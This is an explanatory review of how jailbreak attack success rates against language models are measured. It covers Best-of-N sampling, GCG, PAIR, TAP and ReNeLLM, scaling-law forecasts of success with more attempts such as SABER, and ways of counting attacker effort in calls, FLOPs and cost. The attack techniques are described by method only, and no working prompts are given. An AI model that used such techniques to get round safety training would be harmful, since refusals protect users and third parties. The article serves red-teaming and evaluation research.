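| No stock refusal phrase | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 0% | 50% | 30% |

The baseline of asking 100 times beat the best attack under every judge, although a different attack was best under each one. The baseline had more attempts, since the attacks generated between one and 25 responses per request, so this result doesn't show that the attacks were useless. Some attacks also used a lot of computation to search for a prompt. A fair test would give the baseline and the attacks the same budget.

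The first two columns also show that a one-shot success rate of zero doesn't rule out a high success rate over many attempts. If each of the 50 requests had a 1% chance of success per attempt, a test with one response per request would find no successes about 60% of the time. A test with 100 responses per request would, on average, succeed at least once on 63% of the requests.

The judges differed on how many of these successes were real. Some responses avoided the usual refusal phrases but were incoherent, and each of the 100 attempts gave a judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a success. After reading responses themselves, Nguyen and colleagues put the rate at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate based on subjective judgment. If that estimate is roughly right, repeated attempts exposed harmful behavior that single responses had missed, but the 100% figure was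 more than double the true rate.

Some attacks succeed more often than repeating the same request an equal number of times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and tries a new variant each time. They compared 500 of these attempts with sending the unchanged request 500 times. On three leading models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the success rate with random changes was between 3.5 and 22 times the rate without them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a tougher baseline for more sophisticated attacks because, like repetition, it requires no skill in rewording a request.

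### How success grows with more attempts

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and checked flagged responses by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% with a single unmodified request, 41% with 100 altered versions, and 78% by the end. The final rate on GPT-4o was 89%.

They noticed a regularity in how the rate rose. For many models, it approximately followed a power law, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power:

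$$
-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_K)=aK^{-b}
$$

The left side shrinks as the success rate rises, and reaches zero when every request is broken. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *b* sets how fast the success rate improves. For example, a curve through Claude's rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts has *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, and gives a rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts.

Such a curve is useful for predicting the results of attacks that are too expensive to run. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

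The power law differs from what the formula for a single request predicts. If *p* is fixed, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 1 − *p*, so that chance falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way. They showed that the average can still follow a power law if a small share of problems have extremely low success probabilities. The easy problems are solved early, and the hardest ones then account for most of the remaining failures.

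For example, if a test set has four equal groups of requests, with success probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt, the success rate is 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks most of the next group, so the overall rate climbs steadily even though each group's rate rises quickly once its requests start to break. Real requests also differ in difficulty, and these differences are fairly consistent across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took to break, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8.

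### SABER

The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many requests are very hard to break. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a forecasting method called SABER. A researcher makes a modest number of attempts on every request, estimates how the probability of success varies across requests, and uses that estimate to predict the success rate with more attempts.

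For budgets no larger than the one already tested, no forecast is necessary. Suppose a researcher made *m* attempts on a request, without stopping at the first success, and *c* of them succeeded. The chance that a random selection of *K* of those attempts contains at least one success is

$$
1-\binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}
$$

For instance, if three of 100 attempts succeed, the formula gives a 27% chance of at least one success in a budget of 10 attempts. Averaging this chance over requests gives the best-of-10 rate. Feng and colleagues note that researchers already use this formula to evaluate models that write code, but it works only when the budget, *K*, is at most the number of attempts made, *m*.

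Beyond that point, Feng and colleagues have to assume something about the spread. They use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose height at *p* is proportional to

$$
p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}
$$

A smaller *α* means more requests have a success probability per attempt near 0, and a smaller *β* means more have a probability near 1. The average probability, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the success rate with one attempt per request.

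The next step is to estimate *α* and *β* from the number of successes on each request. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution and attempts are independent, the chance of *c* successes in *m* attempts is

$$
\Pr(c)=\binom{m}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;m-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}
$$

where *B* is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. Feng and colleagues choose the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most probable. This takes account of the fact that a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a small chance of breaking.

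They then average (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> over the fitted distribution to get the share of requests that survive *K* attempts. When *K* is large, this is approximately

$$
1-\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}
$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The fraction does not depend on *K*, so the surviving share shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, at a speed that depends only on *α*. When nearly all requests are broken, −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, so this curve is almost the same as the one Hughes and colleagues found.

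The version of SABER that usually worked best avoids calculating the fraction. It starts from the rate that the researcher measured at *m* attempts and applies only the predicted shrinkage. Dividing the formula for *K* attempts by the formula for *m* attempts cancels the fraction and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$
\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}
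$$

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts, leaving 40% unbroken, and the fit gives *α* = 0.3. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.5, so it falls to 20% and the predicted success rate is 80%. Another tenfold increase halves the unbroken share again, for a predicted success rate of 90%.

The same formula, turned around, gives the budget needed for a target rate. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 102,400 attempts per request. A larger *α* would make it cheaper: with *α* = 0.6, about 3,200 would be enough. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small *α* means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

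Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's abstract and results table give 1.66, but its introduction gives 1.25.) The largest error was six points, for Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini, where the predicted rate was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

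The simpler method treats the share of successful attempts on each request as the true probability that an attempt will succeed. If none of the 100 attempts succeeded, it predicts that none ever will. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 90% for 100 attempts and only 37% for 1,000. The simpler method therefore tends to predict rates that are too low, so beating it is a fairly modest test. Two of the 12 combinations were also easy to predict, because the attack had already succeeded on nearly every request.

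The fit also depends on the number of requests. Using 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. Feng and colleagues warn that *α* and *β* describe a particular attack, model, judge and set of requests, so their values may not apply when any of these changes.

The prediction is uncertain even when the assumptions hold. If the data in the worked example were compatible with any *α* from 0.25 to 0.35, the prediction for 1,000 attempts would range from about 78% to 82%. Feng and colleagues calculate their proposed confidence interval for the anchored estimator in this way. The calculation treats the measured rate at 100 attempts as exact, so the interval leaves out the error in that measurement.

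In their experiments, the ranking of two attacks, ADV-LLM and Best-of-N, also reversed as the number of attempts increased. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write suffixes that make a target comply. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, it had the higher success rate. Best-of-N had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. Klees and colleagues saw a similar reversal in fuzzing, where AFL overtook AFLFast between six and 24 hours. Comparing attacks at an equal number of attempts therefore does not establish which is stronger in general, since the answer can depend on the number chosen.

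### When attempts are not independent

SABER's formulas require each attempt on a request to have the same chance of success, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts. Feng and colleagues make this plausible by treating each attempt as a fresh run in which the attacker writes a new prompt, the target model generates a new response, and the judge gives a new verdict. Many attacks, however, do not run all three steps afresh for each attempt.

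Some attacks use the response to one prompt to write the next, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones, or the attack may get stuck on an approach that does not work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the repeated-attempt formula may not describe such adaptive searches. A researcher who wants to know how an adaptive search performs with ten times the budget may have to run it with that budget.

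The effect of repeated attempts also depends on decoding settings. With greedy decoding, resending the same prompt should add nothing. Hughes and colleagues found that sending unchanged requests 500 times at a temperature of 0 raised the success rate only slightly, because commercial systems are not perfectly deterministic. Best-of-N still worked at that temperature because it changed the prompt each time, but its success rate on text was 0.7 to 28 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1.

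*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proves that, for the same number of attempts, sampling several responses to each variant of a prompt never gives an attacker a higher chance of success than using a new variant every time. Suppose half of the variants of a request work 20% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who tries ten new variants once each has a 65% chance of at least one success. Trying a single variant ten times lowers this to 45%, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that can't work.

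Some variants are more likely to succeed than others. When Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had succeeded once and sent each another 100 times, the average share of harmful responses ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most requests, a random variant is far less likely to succeed than these prompts were, but even they failed more than half the time on average. A prompt's success therefore depends partly on its wording and partly on luck. "1,000 attempts" could mean 1,000 variants with one response each or ten variants with 100 responses each, and these can give quite different success rates.

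### Rival growth curves

Several groups proposed other curves in 2026. The disagreement is mainly about the hardest requests, because they determine how the success rate changes with more attempts once the easy ones have been jailbroken.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the type of curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Without an attack, or with a weak one, they find a power law like SABER's. Under a strong attack, the surviving share falls much faster:

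$$
1-\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx C\,K^{-\nu}e^{-\mu K}
$$

*C* is a constant, and *ν* plays the same role as *α* in SABER. *μ* is new and depends on the safest request in the population. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of breaking, *μ* is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For a minimum chance of 1%, that factor is 0.99<sup>*K*</sup>, which falls to 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

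Biroli disagrees with both accounts. In this model, the logarithm of a request's success probability follows a bell curve, so the probabilities have a log-normal distribution. Such a distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. If *p* = e<sup>−*E*</sup>, where *E* has mean *M* and standard deviation *σ*, the surviving share is roughly

$$
1-\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-K e^{-E})\big],\qquad E\sim\mathcal{N}(M,\sigma^2)
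$$

Here 𝔼 means an average over requests. This curve resembles a power law over short stretches, but its exponent keeps rising. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the surviving requests under SABER with *α* = 0.3, whereas under Biroli's law it removes a larger fraction of them each time.

To compare the laws, Biroli ran a variant of Best-of-N that adds random noise to a model's internal representation of each request, using 400 AdvBench requests on two small Qwen2.5 models. Biroli fitted each law on up to 100 prompt variants per request, then used it to predict the surviving share at up to 10,000. Predictions from Biroli's law were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's were off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. A plain power law was less accurate than either. Biroli's law was still the most accurate when a stricter judge labeled the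 responses.

This is good evidence for a drifting exponent in these two models, although Biroli's fit used many more responses per variant than the forecasts required. The practical advantage of modeling the drift can be small. On the smaller model, the two laws were about equally accurate up to 300 attempts. After that, fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unsuccessful on average, so even a twofold error in that fraction changes the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

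Biroli also suggests that the exponential fall Halder and colleagues observed may instead result from the test set's finite size. One request in the set is the hardest. Once the attack has very probably broken all the others, the surviving share depends on that request alone, and a single request's chance of surviving always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In support of this, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential fall began later in larger subsets.

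That explanation fits Biroli's data, but it doesn't rule out a real minimum chance of success under the attacks that Halder and colleagues tested. They added GCG suffixes and other optimized text to requests, whereas Biroli's attack used random noise. Repeating the subset test on their data would help decide between the two explanations.

| Law | Spread of success probabilities | Surviving share as attempts increase |
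|---|---|---|
| SABER | Beta distribution | Falls as a fixed power |
| Power law with exponential factor | Even the safest request has a minimum chance | Falls as a power at first, then exponentially |
| Drifting exponent | Log-normal distribution | Falls as a power that keeps increasing |

All three laws imply that the success rate approaches 100% if the attacker keeps trying. Hughes and colleagues thought their results suggested this too, but wanted confirmation at much larger budgets. Other evidence suggests that some attacks level off. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) studied four types of attack and described their progress with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens out. It measured effort in computation instead of attempts, so its curve isn't directly comparable with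 the others.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case where SABER's assumption about the spread failed. The paper applied SABER to an attack that combined several techniques and found two distinct groups of requests. One group broke on nearly every attempt, while the other rarely broke, and many requests did not break in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution could not describe this pattern. The paper then added a third possibility, a group of requests with no chance of breaking, but the fit was still poor.

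Forecasts depend heavily on whether such a group exists. In the earlier example, an attack broke 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and SABER predicted 90% at 10,000. If 30% of the requests could never break, the rate would not exceed 70% with any number of attempts. A test with 100 attempts per request can hardly distinguish these cases. If a request had a 0.01% chance of breaking per attempt, all 100 attempts would fail 99% of the time, but 10,000 attempts would break it with a probability of 63%.

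## How should the attacker's effort be counted?

Two attacks that make the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of work. Best-of-N changes a request at random, which takes almost no computation. GCG may run the target model on hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step of its search. Other attacks use a second language model, called the attacker model, to write their prompts, and some run a judge after each response to decide whether to continue. A long answer also takes more computation than a one-line refusal.

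Early stopping makes the actual cost lower than the budget. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who stops at the first success makes this many attempts on average:

$$
\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}
$$

With a budget of 100 attempts, an attack that stops at its first success makes about 10 attempts on average if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 63 if the chance is 1%. Stopping rules also differ between attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks, each with its own rule. One stopped when its judge gave the top score, and another stopped after 20 steps without improvement. An attack that relies on its own judge may stop too early if that judge mistakes a harmless response for a success.

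Some attackers also do work in advance and reuse it. If preparation takes effort *F* and each request then takes *v*, the average effort per request over *n* requests is *F*/*n* + *v*. An attack that needs 10,000 model calls for preparation and one call per request afterwards averages 101 calls per request over 100 requests, but only 1.1 over 100,000. Researchers often don't count preparation at all. As Boreiko and colleagues point out, a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as no effort under their own accounting, and two of the attacks they tested start from prompts that others had already developed. They argue that such prompts are of limited value to attackers because developers are likely to patch newer models against them.

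### Counting calls to the target model

*Fair ASR*, from August 2026, proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target model. Each response the target generates counts as one call, even if several are generated for the same prompt. Refusals, blocked responses and responses generated during the attack's warm-up all count.

Counting calls to the target works best for attacks on commercial models. Every attack has to call the target, and anyone can count the calls without knowing how large the model is. Providers also limit calls with quotas and look for abuse, so an attacker with plenty of computing power may still lose an account after too many suspicious requests.

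The success rate in *Fair ASR*, ASR@*B*, is the best-of-*K* rate with a budget of *B* calls per request. Plotting it for every budget from one call up to *B* gives a success-budget curve. The paper also reports average target calls. If *c*ᵢ is the number of the first successful call on request *i*, or *B* if none succeeds, then

$$
\mathrm{ATC}_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i=\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b\big)
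$$

where ASR@0 is zero. The second form follows because an attack makes another call only on requests that it has not yet broken. It also means that the average equals the area above the success-budget curve, so very different curves can have similar averages. Suppose one attack breaks half the requests on its first call and never breaks the others, while another breaks every request on its 50th call. With a budget of 100, they average 50.5 and 50 calls, but their success rates are 50% and 100%.

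The experiment compared 11 attacks: three sets of handwritten templates, Best-of-N, and seven attacks that use an attacker model. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, an attack called TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, a difference of 34 requests. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a difference of nine requests. TAP averaged fewer calls (16.2 against 27.4) because it broke many requests sooner.

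Rankings also changed on JailbreakBench, a second set of 100 requests. The table gives average success rates across five target models for five of the attacks.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
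| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed with the budget. PAIR, for example, ranked last of the eight attacks after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. Best-of-N may have been at a disadvantage because the target models ran at temperature 0, where Hughes and colleagues had found it less effective.

The simplest attacks did well in this comparison. On the HarmBench requests, CodeAttack, a set of eight templates, had an average success rate of 90.7% across the five models within eight calls, while Best-of-N averaged 81.3% within 100. But a count of calls doesn't include the work of writing the templates.

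A count of target calls leaves out the attacker model's work, so *Fair ASR* records attacker calls separately. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but made an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM also ran a separate model to check each rewritten prompt, and neither count includes those checks. ReNeLLM therefore needed fewer target calls partly because it did more of its work with other models.

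Attacker calls are not a uniform unit of effort, because ten calls to a strong attacker model may achieve more than ten calls to a weak one. When the team replaced one attacker model with another of about the same size, the AutoDAN attack's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, although the rates for the other six attacks changed by at most 5.1 points. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which tests more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, finds that more capable models are better attackers.

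### Counting computation

Another approach puts all of this work on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed this in June 2026. For a model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens, they use the standard approximation

$$
C\approx 2NL
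$$

The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating gradients costs about twice as much again. For an attack that only fills in templates, one attempt costs

$$
c=2N_{M}L_{\mathrm{gen}}+2N_{J}L_{J}
$$

where *N*<sub>M</sub> and *N*<sub>J</sub> are the sizes of the target model and the judge, *L*<sub>gen</sub> is the length of the response, and *L*<sub>J</sub> is the length of the text that the judge reads. An attacker model adds a similar term of its own. A step of GCG adds the equivalent of 131 passes over the prompt.

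The team then limits the attack to one attempt, then two, and so on up to ten. At each limit, they record the share of requests broken and the average computation spent per request, allowing for early stopping. Plotting the share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the first limit where the attack breaks at least half of the requests. If the attack never breaks half, the value is infinite.

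Ehghaghi and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that picks templates at random. The table shows some of their results on 200 HarmBench requests. It includes 95% confidence intervals, calculated across ten runs, only where the intervals exceed half a percentage point. One TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| Target model | Attack | Success rate, 10 attempts | TFLOPs to 50% risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|
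| Tulu 3 8B, base | JailBroken | 100% | 9.2 ± 0.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | PAIR | 100% | 11.2 ± 0.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | GCG | 100% | 59.3 ± 1.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | JailBroken | 67% ± 2 | 40.9 ± 2.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | PAIR | 75% ± 2 | 79.9 ± 4.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | GCG | 52% ± 3 | 521.2 ± 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 99% ± 1 | 20.0 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | JailBroken | 94% ± 1 | 22.8 ± 1.6 |
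| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 73% ± 1 | 399.7 ± 14.5 |

In the Tulu 3 rows, all three attacks reached 100% success on the base model, which has had no safety training, but GCG needed about six times as much computation as JailBroken to break half the requests. On the DPO version, which developers had trained on pairs of better and worse responses, the ranking of PAIR and JailBroken depended on the measure. PAIR broke more requests in ten attempts, but it took about twice as much computation to reach 50%.

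Safety training can also increase the compute one attack needs while reducing the compute another needs. PAIR needed 31.3 ± 1.6 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on Qwen3 4B, and 44.8 ± 3.9 TFLOPs on a version with extra safety training. GCG did not reach 50% risk on the original model within ten steps, but it reached 50% on the retrained version with 189.0 ± 12.3 TFLOPs.

An infinite value here means only that ten steps were not enough. Boreiko and colleagues gave GCG up to 500 steps, so Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a very small search by comparison.

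### Do the totals include the judge?

The published totals do not fit the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report. They put the average response at 180 to 320 tokens and the judge's input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. For a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, a 250-token response and a 2,000-token input give

$$
2(8\times10^{9})(250)+2(8\times10^{9})(2{,}000)=4\ \text{TFLOPs}+32\ \text{TFLOPs}
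$$

One attempt should therefore take about 36 TFLOPs, or about 32 with the shortest reported lengths. Yet JailBroken's total on the Tulu 3 base model is 9.2 TFLOPs, less than the judge's share alone.

The totals must include the judge's compute, because the result for the smallest model is too high without it. That model has 0.5 billion parameters, so a 320-token response takes 0.32 TFLOPs and even ten attempts would take only 3.2. JailBroken's total on it is 8.2 TFLOPs, and the judge is the only other compute the formula counts for this attack. The paper's appendices do not mention excluding the judge. According to them, the team cut each request to 1,000 characters and each response to 1,500 before judging, which leaves far too little text to fill a 2,000-token input.

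The mismatch probably arises because the reported lengths are in characters, with about four characters to a token, though the paper doesn't confirm this. One attempt on the base model would then take about 1 TFLOP for the response and 8 for the judge, close to the published 9.2. A GCG step would take about 61 TFLOPs in total, close to the published 59.3.

If this is right, the judge accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the effort counted for JailBroken on the base model. An attacker who read the responses themselves would not need the judge. Boreiko and colleagues count a judge only if it is part of the attack, which seems closer to an attacker's actual effort.

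The judge also affects comparisons between large and small models. Ehghaghi and colleagues stress that going from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B raised the computation needed for GCG 20-fold and for JailBroken only 2.8-fold. But the judge uses the same amount of computation whichever model is the target, while each step of GCG's search uses more on a larger model. With the shorter text lengths, the computation for one GCG attempt rises about fivefold and for one JailBroken attempt by about 10%. The average number of attempts would then have risen roughly fourfold for GCG and 2.5-fold for JailBroken, a much smaller contrast. Readers need the number of attempts as well as the total computation to judge whether a larger model is harder to jailbreak.

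The formula for the paper's other summary measure, average efficiency, doesn't match the units in the paper's tables. The formula divides the area under the risk-compute curve by the total computation, which gives an average success rate. The tables report success per TFLOP, which would require dividing by computation a second time. Compute to 50% risk is easier to interpret.

### Earlier uses of FLOPs and their limits

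Jailbreak researchers had used FLOPs before. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the computation that attackers and defenders spend, mainly on classification tasks. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) used total FLOPs to compare jailbreaks under a filter that blocks prompts with too many rare pairs of neighboring tokens.

One of their experiments shows that attacks with equal success rates can require very different amounts of compute. They ran PRS, a random-search attack, on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. It succeeded on 62% of them both under the token-pair filter and under a filter that used Llama 2 itself to judge how natural a prompt was. But it used a median of 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs under the token-pair filter and 23.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> under the other, about 4.5 times as much.

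The two teams would disagree about what this difference means. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers could protect a model by making attacks take more effort, as well as by making them fail. Boreiko and colleagues worry that the added effort creates a false sense of security, because researchers with limited computing power may miss jailbreaks. Both could be right, since requiring more effort deters some attackers but also makes it harder to find out how often a determined one would succeed.

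Studies differ on which attacks use computation most efficiently. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* finds that attacks that rewrite prompts are more efficient than attacks that use optimization. Boreiko and colleagues found that PRS, an optimization attack, had the best combination of success rate and FLOPs. However, PRS starts from a ready-made prompt, and they could not count the effort of developing it. The disagreement may therefore be partly due to differences in how effort was counted.

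FLOPs are most useful when attackers run the target model on their own hardware, because they pay for all the computation. They are less useful for commercial models, because the formula requires the model's size, which is usually secret. A FLOP total also doesn't show where the work took place. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and then tried them on Qwen3 8B, where the suffixes succeeded on 15% ± 2 of requests within ten attempts. An attacker could do nearly all of that work on a small private model, and the provider of the larger model would see only the finished prompts.

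### Money, tokens and time

Researchers can combine different resources by adding up what they cost at actual prices. In the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM made one target call and 17.5 attacker calls per request to reach 60%. PAIR makes about one attacker call for each target call, so it averaged roughly seven of each. Leaving out the cost of the model that checks ReNeLLM's prompts, ReNeLLM is cheaper if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. The difference is likely to be that large when the target is an expensive commercial model and the attacker is a small open one. If both models cost the same to run, PAIR is cheaper. Prices change, so a dollar cost is hard to interpret later unless the researcher also reports the date and the number of calls.

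Counting tokens captures the length of prompts and responses, which counting calls misses. *Fair ASR* lets reasoning models generate up to 3,072 tokens per call and other models up to 1,024, so two calls can differ greatly in length. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and providers usually charge different prices for input and output tokens. A single token total across all the models would hide both differences.

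Time is the natural budget for fuzzers because researchers can run them for the same number of hours on identical machines. It suits jailbreak attacks less well, because how long an attack takes depends on the hardware, how many attempts run in parallel and how quickly the provider responds. One of the attacks that Boreiko and colleagues tested originally stopped after one minute. They removed that limit, which made the attack impossible to compare with the others, and allowed the attack more computation.

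Some researchers report several measures, which lets readers choose the one that fits their threat model. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) gives calls, FLOPs and seconds for each attack, but averages them only over successful runs. Suppose an attack uses one unit of computation on each of 10 requests that it breaks, and 100 units on each of 90 that it doesn't. The average over successful runs is one unit, but the attacker has used 9,010 units to get 10 successes, or 901 units for each. An average that leaves out failures can make an attack seem to need little computation because the attack succeeds only on easy requests.

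### How much do an attack's settings matter?

How a budget is allotted can also change which attack scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues showed this on Vicuna 7B with the template attack DeepInception and a rewriting attack that rephrases a request over several rounds. At first, DeepInception had one response per request, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting led by 64% to 32%. They then gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, and DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

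Rewriting's earlier lead may not have come only from having up to 25 responses. The change also removed four of its five starting points, so it explored fewer kinds of prompt. Five searches of one round each would have used the same number of responses and might have given a different result. Rewriting also uses extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals, so the two attacks still did not use equal computation. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests and did not repeat the experiment, so they do not claim that the same reversal would happen again.

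*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measures how much an attack's result depends on its settings. It compares the success rate of the best configuration, the average over all configurations, and the union, which is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. It summarizes the gap between the best and the average as

$$
\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}
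$$

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only a few work. The paper tests PAIR in nine configurations and bijection learning, an attack that uses an invented code, in 36. All tests use the same 100 HarmBench requests.

| Attack and target model | Best | Average | Union | VSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
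| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

Not all of these large gaps come from the choice of settings. PAIR's nine configurations combine three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision, so the average mixes small budgets with larger ones. When every configuration uses three rounds on Mistral 7B, the average is 59% and VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14. Most of the apparent sensitivity in this case therefore came from differences in budget.

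The average also depends on which configurations a researcher includes. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Without them, the average would be 8.1% instead of 2.7%, and VSM would fall from 0.84 to 0.52. Dropping them just because they failed would be wrong, but a researcher could also make an attack look unreliable by adding settings that nobody would use.

The union counts a request as a success if any of the 36 bijection configurations works, so it takes 36 attempts per request, while the best configuration takes only one. Some of the union's extra successes may come from repetition, so a fairer test would also run the best configuration 36 times.

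The paper considers the objection that researchers should report the best configuration because it represents what an attacker can really do. It accepts that the best result is useful but argues that a defender also needs to know which other requests are vulnerable. The right number depends on the attacker. The best rate describes someone who already knows which settings work, the average describes someone who picks a setting at random, and the union describes someone who tries every setting, so their effort includes all the attempts.

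### What is a fairly tuned rival?

Researchers who introduce a new attack usually spend a long time improving it, and may then run older attacks once with their default settings. This comparison partly measures how much effort went into each attack. To make it fair, researchers can give each attack the same tuning budget, such as 20 configurations tried on a separate set of requests. They can then compare each attack's best configuration on new requests, using the same attack budget for all. Choosing settings on the test requests would favor attacks with more settings to try, since some would do well there by luck.

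An attack's settings also need to suit the budget. *Fair ASR* let PAIR revise its prompt up to 100 times in succession, while Boreiko and colleagues ran 20 conversations of three steps each. A long search can get stuck, so the way PAIR's calls were arranged may partly explain its fall from third to sixth place as the budget grew. Someone with 100 calls would want to try both arrangements before concluding that PAIR is weak.

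The best settings can differ between target models. *Fair ASR* also introduces an attack called ReCode and tests it with different components removed. Removing one component lowered ReCode's success rate on GPT-5 from 85% to 49%, but raised it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46% to 57%. Tuning an attack on one model and testing it on another could therefore put it at an unfair disadvantage, unless the threat model assumes that the attacker can't practice on the real target.

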